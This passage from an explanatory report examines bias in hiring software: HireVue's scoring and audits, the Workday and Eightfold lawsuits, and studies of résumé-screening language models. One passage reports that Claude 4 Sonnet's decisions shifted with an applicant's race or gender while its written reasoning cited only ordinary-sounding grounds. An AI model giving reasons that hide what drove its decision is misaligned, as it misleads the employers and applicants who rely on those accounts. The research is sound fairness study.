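The 2025 statement says that HireVue checks for and reduces differences by gender, age, and race or ethnicity, but it doesn't list disability or accent. The company has consulted groups representing autistic candidates and published research on how autistic job seekers do in its games, but a training penalty can reduce a gap for a group only if the data records who belongs to it. After launch, HireVue's checks depend on clients supplying their applicants' demographic data.

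### Correcting the raters instead

A vendor could also try to correct the ratings before training a model on them. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) explored this in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*. They used a different tool, Autoview, made by Aspiring Minds, a subsidiary of the assessment company SHL. Autoview scored facial expressions and speech patterns as well as words. Two of the five authors worked for Aspiring Minds, which supplied the interviews and a simplified version of the software.

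The team recruited 926 online workers in the United States and 1,133 people in India with experience in human resources. Each grader evaluated three interviews picked at random from a set of 100, presented as text, audio or video, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to hire each applicant. Graders also answered questionnaires about their own attitudes. Because the team assigned interviews at random, a consistent difference between graders with different attitudes is unlikely to be due to differences between the applicants. Only 317 of the Indian graders passed the attention checks, but the team kept everyone and reports that excluding those who failed did not change the results.

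The published analysis covers the audio and video conditions:

| Grader characteristic | Effect on ratings, US graders | Effect on ratings, Indian graders |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts own feelings when deciding | Higher | Higher |
| Seeks the best option, not one that is good enough | Higher | Higher |
| Believes in own cultural superiority | Higher | Higher |
| Patriotism | Lower | Not significant |
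| Right-wing authoritarianism | Higher | Not significant |
| Support for women's rights | Not significant | Lower |

The paper contradicts itself on numeracy, reporting in one place that more numerate US graders gave higher scores and in another that they gave lower scores. Most of these results concern leniency, meaning that some kinds of graders score everyone more generously. Differences in leniency are unfair to applicants who get strict graders, but they aren't prejudice against a group. The more worrying result is that Indian graders' belief in their own cultural superiority had an effect on scores that depended strongly on the applicant's sex.

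Teodorescu and colleagues then compared the software with the graders by subtracting each grader's rating from the software's score for the same interview. Most of the effects changed sign, and they concluded that AI corrects for several human biases, but this doesn't follow. The software gives an interview the same score whoever the grader is, so if graders who trust their feelings rate applicants half a point higher, the difference has to be half a point lower. The signs would reverse even if the software scored people at random. The two numbers also measure different things, because the software's score averaged positive emotion, composure and engagement, while the graders were judging whether to hire.

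In a separate test, the team rejected the lowest-scoring third of applicants and compared the software's decisions with the graders'. Overall accuracy was similar for men and women, but the measures based on error rates favoured women in every condition. The test had only 100 applicants and no data on job performance, so we cannot tell whether the software or the graders were closer to the truth.

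Teodorescu and colleagues propose a correction that starts with the graders who score lowest on the measured traits. Suppose the software's scores exceed the human grades by 6 points for the lowest 15% of graders, 5 points for the lowest 10%, and 4 points for the lowest 5%. Extrapolating to a grader with none of these traits gives a gap of 3 points, which they treat as the software's own bias and subtract from every score. Since every candidate loses the same 3 points, the ranking doesn't change. They also assume that the software's bias is the same for every candidate, which rules out bias against a particular group. They call the method preliminary and report no results from using it.

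Recording the graders' traits during training could be more useful than this correction. If graders with a certain trait give an extra half point, the vendor can subtract it before averaging the ratings. It could do the same for a bias that affects only women's scores, if it estimates that effect separately. But these estimates come from comparing graders who have a trait with graders who don't, so the vendor can't use them to detect a prejudice that all the graders share.

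### The end of facial analysis and a disputed audit

HireVue's earlier models scored applicants partly on their facial expressions. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, complained about the models to the Federal Trade Commission. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company said that facial expressions determined 10% to 30% of a candidate's score and language the rest. EPIC also objected that candidates could not see their scores or learn how HireVue had calculated them. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had removed facial analysis from its assessments (Maurer, 2021, *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*).

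HireVue also commissioned an audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* describes it as highly limited. ORCAA examined the company's documentation for one assessment and concluded that the assessment met a legal standard for non-discrimination. Otherwise it talked to staff and outside stakeholders about possible improvements. It did not analyse HireVue's data independently or test its models, whereas the Northeastern team read pymetrics's source code. ORCAA noted in the audit that the assessment was not representative and that it had not evaluated the types of model most likely to produce biased results.

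Brookings accuses HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's audit in a press release and putting it behind a nondisclosure agreement. In a 2025 statement, HireVue quotes ORCAA as concluding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The company's name is in square brackets, so the original sentence may have referred only to the assessment under review. In its 2026 guide, HireVue still lists this conclusion first when answering whether anyone has independently audited it for bias. It also cites an audit by Landers Workforce Science, which found that HireVue's psychological methods met or exceeded industry standards, and says that third parties audit for bias every year.

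### When the software mishears the applicant

An applicant can get an unfairly low score even if every rater was fair. Suppose an applicant with a strong accent gives an excellent answer that a trained rater would understand and give a 5. The transcription software gets half the words wrong, and the model scores the garbled text as a 2. More training ratings would not fix this, because the error occurs before scoring starts. A vendor can check for it by having a person correct the transcript and running the model again. If the score rises, transcription errors had lowered it. To look for prejudice in the ratings, the vendor could have some raters listen to an answer and others read an accurate transcript of it. If the listeners gave lower ratings than the readers for speakers with one accent but not for others, that would suggest the accent had influenced them.

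The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number of words spoken. HireVue reports a rate of 7% to 10% for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, against 15% to 30% for rival services. It also tested non-native speakers, but reports only that Rev.ai did better than the alternatives. The statement gives no error rate for deaf speakers. HireVue sends an answer to a human reviewer if the software detects too little content. This would catch some failures, but might miss a long transcript full of wrong words.

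These problems are central to a complaint that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups filed in March 2025 with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC. It concerns D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who had worked seasonally for the software company Intuit since 2019 and received a bonus every year. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she applied for promotion in 2024 and had to complete an interview on HireVue's platform. She asked for a human captioner, but Intuit told her the software had subtitles. She found no way to turn them on, so she relied on her browser's automatic captions. Intuit rejected her, and she later received feedback advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

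The complaint cites research in which several speech-recognition systems performed ten times worse on deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, getting about every other word wrong. It also cites evidence that language models like the one HireVue adapted can be biased against disabled people and racial minorities, even when the transcript is accurate. It doesn't cite any measurement of HireVue's own scores for deaf applicants.

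The complaint's clearest example of a speech-recognition error involves different software, which Intuit used to measure how closely staff followed a script on calls. The software gave D.K. low marks because it got her words wrong. According to the complaint, Intuit responded by moving her from phone calls to text chat.

HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that Intuit had not used a HireVue AI-based assessment. Intuit also denied the allegations and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. D.K. had inferred from the return address and generic wording of her feedback that HireVue's automated analysis produced it. If Friedman is right, HireVue's scoring models can't have caused the rejection. The claim about captions would remain, because D.K. needed to understand the questions whether a person or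 software scored her answers.

Public Justice, one of the groups that filed the complaint, lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, and none had become public by early December 2026. The EEOC has decided to stop investigating disparate impact. This probably weakens the federal race claim, which relies on that theory, more than the claim that Intuit denied D.K. an accommodation.

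One of HireVue's newer products explicitly scores accent. The 2026 guide says AI Interviewer, which is separate from the AI-scored interviews, can rate applicants' English, including fluency and pronunciation. An employer may be able to justify this for a job that depends on clear speech, but a better transcript would not fix a deaf applicant's low pronunciation score, because the score would not be a transcription error. In October 2026, the ACLU (2026) raised similar concerns about accents and disability in a California complaint against another vendor, Criteria, whose products include AI video interviewing.

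## The lawsuits over Workday's and Eightfold's candidate scores

Workday and Eightfold sell software that compares a job application with the employer's description of the job and produces a match score, a number or label for how well the applicant fits. The software needs only the application, whereas HireVue needs an interview and pymetrics needed a set of games. Applicants have sued both Workday and Eightfold. In *Mobley v. Workday*, they allege discrimination, and in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, they allege that the company's scores are subject to the same law as credit reports. The court in the Workday case has issued several rulings on who can sue and on what grounds, but it has not found that the scores are biased.

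### What goes into a match score

Workday described its original tool, Candidate Skills Match, in answers to the plaintiff's questions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes those answers. The software extracts skills from the job posting and from the application or résumé, then determines how closely the two sets match. The employer sees the result as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or a note that the score is pending or that the software could not produce one.

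In 2024 Workday bought another vendor, HiredScore, and gained two more features. Fetch suggests current employees and past applicants for new openings. Spotlight compares an application with the job. Besides skills, the factors it uses include the job title and description, the location of the role and the candidate, minimum years of experience, and education level and major, according to a joint letter to the court quoted by PPC Land, a marketing trade site. Some of these could act as proxies, such as years of experience for age and location for race.

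Neither description includes the target, meaning what the model was trained to predict. There presumably was one, because Workday says that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). For Candidate Skills Match, the target may only be whether a phrase in a résumé is a skill. The score would then measure how much the résumé's skills overlap with the posting's, and would not be based on anyone's job performance. Spotlight's target could be recruiters' past decisions, experts' ratings of fit or something else, and the likely errors differ in each case.

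### How a manager can move the ranking

The manager influences scores most obviously through the job posting. Suppose a simplified tool scores applicants by the share of the posting's skills that they list. The posting asks for five skills. Applicant A lists four and scores 80%, while applicant B lists three and scores 60%. The manager then adds three recently released programs that the job hardly uses. B lists all three and A lists none, so B now scores 75% (six of eight) and A scores 50% (four of eight). If older applicants are less likely to list such programs, the manager has lowered their scores without mentioning age or changing the scoring tool.

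In a 2025 brief, Workday told the court that employers can enable, disable or ignore its AI features, and can set rules that automatically reject applicants who, for example, say they are unwilling to relocate. Workday says these rules involve no AI.

Some ranking software also learns from which candidates its users accept and reject. Neither Workday's description of Candidate Skills Match nor the quoted description of Spotlight mentions such feedback. But the complaint alleges that another Workday product, the Assessment Connector, detects when an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. Workday's lawyers replied that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI features, though the judge noted that they had introduced no evidence of this.

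A small example shows what this kind of learning would do. A manager reviews 20 suggested candidates, all equally skilled. Ten have a gap in their work history, and the manager accepts three of them. The manager accepts eight of the ten without a gap. The software then starts to average each applicant's match score with the acceptance rate for people like them:

| Applicant | Match score | Acceptance rate for similar people | New score |
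|---|---|---|---|
| C, with a gap | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| D, without a gap | 60 | 80 | 70 |

C was 30 points ahead and is now 10 points behind. Career gaps can be a proxy for illness or for having raised children, so the manager may have unintentionally trained the software to mark down people with disabilities, or women. The manager may not even have a preference about gaps. If the manager didn't care about them, a difference this large would still arise by chance about 7% of the time.

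### Mobley's claims and Workday's answer

Derek Mobley, who sued Workday in February 2023, is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. One of the jobs closely resembled work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., from which he inferred that no person had read the application.

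A hundred rejections in a row are some evidence, but weaker than they seem. If an applicant has a 5% chance of passing each screening, roughly the rate at the company in the *Hiring as Exploration* study, the probability of 100 straight rejections is about 0.6%. With a 2% chance of passing, it is 13%. Many people apply for that many jobs, and the unluckiest are the most likely to sue. The night-time email is also ambiguous, since a customer's own rule about relocation could have triggered it.

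Workday denies the allegations. A spokesperson told HR Dive that customers keep full control of hiring and that the technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". In its 2025 brief, the company compared its recruiting product to Microsoft Word, which customers buy off the shelf and use as they choose. It also said the software does not recommend or screen candidates. The judge, Rita Lin, found this hard to reconcile with Workday's website, which advertised "equitable, AI- and ML-driven job recommendations" that would help customers build diverse teams.

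The complaint also says that Workday's tools integrate "pymetrics", apparently meaning the games vendor, and train only on a company's existing employees. Workday says it does not use pymetrics. Both sides may be describing the same arrangement, because Workday lets customers add other vendors' assessments and can display the scores. If a customer did that with pymetrics, recruiters would see scores influenced by the reference employees on Workday's screen, even though Workday had built none of the model.

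### When a vendor is the employer's agent

Federal discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it. Her July *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let the main claims proceed.

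Lin agreed with Workday that it was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer delegates to it a task that employers traditionally do themselves. She counted rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview as such tasks, whether a person or a program does them.

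At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyers to imagine a vendor that builds its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college and hides this from the employers using it. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. So unless the vendor could be held liable as the employer's agent, it appeared that nobody would be liable.

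Lin also described where a vendor's liability ends. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent. Nor is Workday an agent when its software only applies criteria that the employer chose.

A vendor's safest legal position is that its software faithfully applies each customer's preferences, but vendors sell bias-free tools on the claim that they improve on those preferences. A score that has learned a manager's preferences from feedback would be hard to classify, because the software's own weights would encode the employer's preferences. Lin has not decided how much of any disparity comes from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's own algorithms.

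The 2024 ruling decided only whether the case could continue. At that stage a judge assumes the factual allegations are true, so Lin did not find that Workday had acted as anyone's agent or that its tools had discriminated. She dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims and let the disparate-impact claims proceed. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting vendor liability in April 2024. A year later, an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement lower priority.

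### Who counts as "not recommended"

In May 2025 Lin provisionally certified a nationwide collective for the age claim. In a collective action, people with similar claims can join one lawsuit by opting in. This one was open to anyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and had been "denied employment recommendations". Applicants met that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and the software either passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

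Lin said a "low" score could qualify as a denial, and told the parties to work out which labels count as a recommendation. That choice could determine whether there is a disparity at all. Suppose the software scores 1,000 applicants aged 40 or over and 1,000 younger ones. It labels 150 of the older group "strong", 350 "good", 300 "fair" and 200 "low". It labels 250 of the younger group "strong", 350 "good", 250 "fair" and 150 "low".

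| Labels that count as a recommendation | Aged 40 or over | Under 40 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 15% | 25% | 0.60 |
| Strong or good | 50% | 60% | 0.83 |
| Strong, good or fair | 80% | 85% | 0.94 |

The Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, don't cover age discrimination, but the same problem arises with any cutoff. The best cutoff would be the one recruiters use in practice. If they open only the applications marked "strong", the first row matters most.

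Workday warned that the collective could include hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice from the people affected. In July 2025 she ruled that the collective also covered applicants scored by the HiredScore features, and in December the court approved a plan for notifying people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

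### The rulings of 2026

A week before the plaintiffs' motion for class certification was due, their lawyers asked for six more months. In a January order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) wrote that the lawyers' conduct raised "serious questions" about whether they could adequately represent the class and the collective.

The plaintiffs did better on the law. In March, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age-discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, HR Dive reported. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. A higher court could still reverse her, which would end the federal age claim regardless of the evidence about the scores.

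On June 22 Lin also refused to dismiss several other claims. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the ruling. Applicants who live outside California can sue Workday under the state's anti-discrimination law because the company allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday can be liable for its own conduct even if the employer is not.

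Lin also allowed a disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. Hughes alleges that hiring algorithms can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns in a work history that suggest treatment and recovery. These would be proxies, like the career gap in the example above, but nobody has yet shown that Workday's software uses them. Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools in its own hiring. The plaintiffs had added both without permission.

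### The motion to break up the collective

By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the collective. On November 10 Workday asked Lin to decertify it and, in a separate filing, opposed certification of classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny, which links to both filings and cites a Reuters report on them, says both will be heard on March 9, 2027. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) had reported in September that the class hearing would be in March. If Lin decertifies the collective, its members would have to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), and few people could afford to do that over one rejected application.

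Workday's main argument is that, for the overwhelming majority of these people, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Under a plan the court set in August 2025, an outside administrator checked whether people had applied to an employer that used one of the features. But an employer can turn a feature on without using it for every job, so passing that check does not prove that the software scored a particular application.

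Workday also makes a much weaker argument, that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But people join this kind of lawsuit because employers rejected them, so their declarations would look much the same whether or not the scores did any harm. A better test would compare older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer. Suppose that with the features off, 10% of older and 12% of younger applicants get an interview, a ratio of 0.83. If the figures with the features on are 8% and 14%, the ratio is 0.57, and the scores are a plausible cause. It would be better still to compare the same employers before and after they turned a feature on. Workday has acknowledged that it can see whether a customer has enabled its AI features.

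Workday also says that whether it acted as an agent has to be judged job by job, because recruiters and hiring managers make the decisions. If the court accepts this, the group claims will probably end. But job-by-job analysis is good statistical practice, since pooling the pymetrics positions hid large racial gaps at some of them. To sue as a group, the plaintiffs have to challenge one common system, and the average effect of that system could be small even if its effect is severe for some jobs.

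### Bias tests that stay confidential

After more than three years of litigation, the plaintiffs apparently still cannot calculate a selection rate by age. Workday says their expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not include it, and that the expert gave no opinion on whether the software caused any disparity. The plaintiffs may still be able to estimate age, because Lin expected in 2025 that graduation years or work histories would often be available as a stand-in.

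Workday has run bias tests, but the plaintiffs can't see the data. On May 29, 2026, Laurel Beeler, the magistrate judge handling discovery, ruled that attorney-client privilege protects it because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that Beeler did not think Workday had waived the privilege by telling the public about the testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". They advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that privilege can protect it too.

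That is sensible advice for a vendor, but it makes the vendor's public claims less informative. A company can truthfully advertise that it tests for bias while keeping the results secret, even from people who are suing it over bias. It is also unclear what Workday tested. A year earlier, the plaintiffs had asked for the data on group membership used to evaluate bias in its models, and Workday replied that "no such data exists" (Beeler, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The two positions may be compatible, since Workday could have inferred people's groups from their names, for example, or run the tests later.

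The plaintiffs also asked Workday for its customers' applicant data so they could calculate selection rates directly. Beeler denied the request because Workday has no right to demand that data from its customers. Meanwhile, some of the customers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed were telling them to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

She did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce, including the EEO-1 forms on which US employers count their staff by job category, race and sex. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so the reports may show what it knew about possible disparities. But EEO-1 forms don't record age, and they cover employees, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate a selection rate.

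### Is a match score a consumer report?

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, avoid most of these difficulties because they don't have to prove bias. They allege that Eightfold profiles and scores applicants without adequate disclosure, and they want applicants to be able to see their scores. They base their argument on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that covers background checks for jobs as well as credit reports.

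Under the Act, a consumer report is information on matters such as a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a consumer reporting agency supplies for decisions about credit, insurance or employment. A consumer reporting agency is a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, usually for a fee, to supply these reports to others. If Eightfold's match scores fit these definitions, an employer would need an applicant's written permission before obtaining one and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Eightfold would have to give applicants access to their files and investigate any information they disputed.

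A score could therefore break this law or comply with it whether or not it is biased against any group. Eightfold denies the claims. Mills discussed the case in late November 2026 and mentioned no ruling.

As with Workday's liability, the outcome of the Eightfold case may depend on whether the vendor evaluates applicants or only supplies a tool. If an employer runs Eightfold's software on the applications it receives, the score looks like the employer's own assessment, which the Act doesn't cover. If Eightfold adds information from other sources to an applicant's profile, Eightfold looks more like a credit bureau.

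Even if applicants win, they might not be able to get their match scores from Eightfold. The Act lets agencies withhold risk scores and similar predictors when people ask for their files, and Eightfold could argue that a match score is one of these. The employer's duty to provide a copy of the report before rejecting someone would then matter more.

An applicant who saw the profile behind a score could correct factual errors, such as a skill the software had missed. But they could not work out selection rates from a single score, or tell from it what Eightfold trained its model to predict or whether managers can adjust the result. If thousands of applicants pooled their scores along with their age, race and sex, researchers could look for gaps between groups, though the volunteers might not be typical of all applicants.

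*Mobley* could reveal more if the plaintiffs obtain the customers' records. They could use each applicant's label, approximate age and outcome to calculate selection rates for each job. Documents on how Workday and HiredScore trained their models should show what the models were built to predict. Finding out whether "strong" applicants do better work than "fair" ones would also require performance data from employers that hired both.

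## Language models that screen résumés

Workday and Eightfold built their software for hiring, but an employer can also use a general language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT, by giving it a job description and a résumé and asking whether to interview the applicant. The model doesn't have to be trained on the employer's past decisions, but a manager's preferences can still influence the results through the instructions. The model also has biases from its training. Researchers have measured those biases in dozens of models, but they have hardly begun to measure the effect of a manager's instructions.

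### From a prompt to a score

A language model predicts how a text will continue, and its developer usually trains it in two stages. Pre-training fits the model to a large amount of text, including text about jobs and the groups of people who do them. Post-training uses example answers and ratings of the model's own answers to make it follow instructions and avoid replies the developer considers harmful. Neither stage normally rewards the model for picking people who turn out to be good at a job.

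The recruiter, or a company that supplies the software, writes a prompt asking for a yes or no, a score, or a choice between two applicants. The prompt contains the job description and the résumé, and may also include the manager's criteria or a few résumés the manager has already rated. The software can rank 500 people by running the prompt once for each résumé and sorting the scores.

A few rated examples give a model very little information about what the manager wants. Suppose a manager supplies six résumés, three rated good and three rated bad, and half of all applicants have some irrelevant trait, such as having played a team sport. The chance that all the good résumés have the trait and none of the bad ones do, or the reverse, is 1 in 32. If résumés contain 100 such traits, each independent of the others, about three will match the ratings perfectly by luck. Several patterns can therefore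 fit the examples, and the model's earlier training will influence which one it follows.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers test for a model's own bias by giving it two résumés that differ in a single detail, usually the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 such pairs through each of 14 models. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to one candidate at a time. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It said yes to only the candidate with a typically White name in 953 pairs, and to only the candidate with a typically Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs gives White names an advantage of 2.1 percentage points.

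Repeating the test with a manager's criteria in the prompt shows how the criteria change the gap between men and women. Suppose a model with a neutral prompt passes 50% of résumés with men's names and 52% of the same résumés with women's names. With the criteria added, it passes 40% of the men's and 34% of the women's. The criteria have shifted the gap by eight percentage points against women, even if they never mention sex.

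Swapping names won't catch every harmful criterion. A manager who asks for an unbroken work history penalises men and women with career gaps equally, so changing the name has no effect. The tester has to add or remove the gap, then find out how many men and women in the real applicant pool have one.

The way test résumés are written can distort a test for bias. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, use language models to write the résumés in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They generate a neutral version first and then add one trait, because a model that writes both versions freely might make one candidate look better qualified. They also warn that a model may prefer text in its own style, so they recommend using one family of models to write the résumés and another to score them.

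Yashwant and colleagues don't measure how strong that preference is. If it is strong, an applicant could gain an advantage by writing a résumé with the same model the employer uses to screen. A tester could check this by having several models write résumés from the same facts and comparing their scores.

### Which groups the models favour

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ran an early test of language models that retrieve résumés matching a job. According to Yashwant and colleagues, the test found many of the same race and gender disparities that researchers had documented in older hiring software. But in tests by Gao and colleagues, no model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White or male candidates, and most leaned the other way. The table shows results for seven of the 14 models, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White or male candidates.

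| Model | Release | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
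| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. That is plausible, but their sample includes only one model from before 2024, GPT-3.5-turbo.

Most of the gaps are small, but a gap of a few percentage points matters more when a model approves few candidates. Claude 3 Haiku approved only about 25%, so a 5.8-point gap around that average means approval rates of roughly 22% for men and 28% for women. The impact ratio is 0.79, just below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule.

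An average gap near zero can also hide many changed decisions. Gemini-2.5-flash had a gender gap of 0.03 percentage points, but the two candidates got different answers in 3,759 of 48,048 pairs, or 7.8%. The model favoured the man in 1,873 of these pairs and the woman in 1,886. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, or a reaction to particular names that has nothing to do with gender. Swapping one man's name for another's would help show how much. Either way, an applicant can lose an interview for a reason unrelated to their qualifications, and an audit that compares group averages won't detect this.

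Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations, using profiles that stated each candidate's group. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025) also found that models tended to choose applicants without a disability over equally qualified applicants who disclosed one.

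In the field experiments on human hiring that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer. A disabled applicant might therefore do better with one of these models than with a typical employer, but still lose out to an otherwise identical applicant without a disability.

### What post-training changes

Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after post-training. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large.

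The earlier versions hardly responded to qualifications at all. A program that chooses almost at random will show little bias, so their low bias does not show that they are fairer screeners. Post-training increased the weight the models gave to qualifications three- to fivefold. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew by somewhat more than that, and the disability penalty grew by less.

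Post-training data may be one reason the models treat disability differently. Wang and colleagues examined the safety-related examples in the post-training data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. Material advocating equal standing for disabled people was 34% less common than equivalent material on gender and 40% less common than that on race. This fits the pattern, but they did not test whether retraining the model with more such material would shrink the penalty.

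Age follows a similar pattern to disability. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten open models to choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They changed one applicant's race, gender and age in all eight combinations and ran each comparison 20 times, reversing the order of the applicants in half the runs. Post-training lowered older applicants' callback rate by 3.6 percentage points relative to that of younger applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models. In Olmo, the age bias grew during training on example answers, the same stage in which the model improved most at matching applicants to jobs.

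Post-training also made the models' decisions more alike. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, ranging from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the increased agreement to qualifications, as one would expect of better screeners, and most of the inequality between groups to age. An applicant whom one screener scores badly may do no better by applying elsewhere, as with the employers that shared pymetrics' models.

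### Why the direction depends on the prompt and the task

Developers can remove much of the measured bias in simple tests by telling the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this with four anti-bias instructions and 111 information technology résumés. They then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture. With the same instructions, Mistral Small 24B's gap went from 2 points to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction when they had to answer only yes or no.

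Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap in those three. The gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this part, the team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The gender gaps followed the same pattern, but they were smaller and favoured women.

Part of the instability could be simple arithmetic. As with HireVue's scores, a fixed difference between groups produces a lower impact ratio at a stricter cutoff. But these tests report the gap in percentage points, which is widest when about half of the applicants pass. If a model's internal score for one group is always 0.2 standard deviations lower than for another, the gap changes like this:

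| Higher-scoring group passes | Lower-scoring group passes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.6% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 42.1% | 7.9 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 3.1 |

When a model accepts most résumés, a prompt that makes it more selective can therefore turn a barely visible gap into a large one without changing the model's leaning. A forced choice between two otherwise identical résumés is even more sensitive, because a tiny leaning can decide it.

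The direction of the gender bias changes with the question, however, and arithmetic can't explain that. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were up to three times as likely to hire them. The same models recommended paying women less, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar they recommended for men. Post-training may cover hiring discrimination better than salary advice, where models may fall back on pay patterns in their original training text, but the study doesn't establish that this is the cause.

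The effect of an applicant's race or gender also depends on the model's task. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models summarise résumés and rank applicants. Changing the applicant's race led to meaningful differences in the summaries more often than changing the gender did, while the rankings were highly sensitive to both. Using a model only to write summaries does not avoid the problem, because a recruiter may base a decision on the summary.

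Karvonen and Marks tested whether the company effect came from the phrases about people from all backgrounds in Meta's description of its culture. The gap stayed about the same when they deleted every such phrase. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the applicant's group. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an employer who read it would find only ordinary-sounding grounds for each rejection.

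Their own remedy changes the model's internal calculations. A model represents a text as long lists of numbers, and the average difference between its numbers for White and Black candidates gives a direction associated with race. If White candidates average 4 along that direction and Black candidates average 2, the software sets everyone to 3. This usually brought the gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5, with only a small loss of general ability in most of the models. It also worked when the clue to race was membership of a college alumni network, which would remain after names were deleted. But it requires access to the model's internals, which an employer renting a commercial model over the internet doesn't normally have.

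### A manager's criteria and examples

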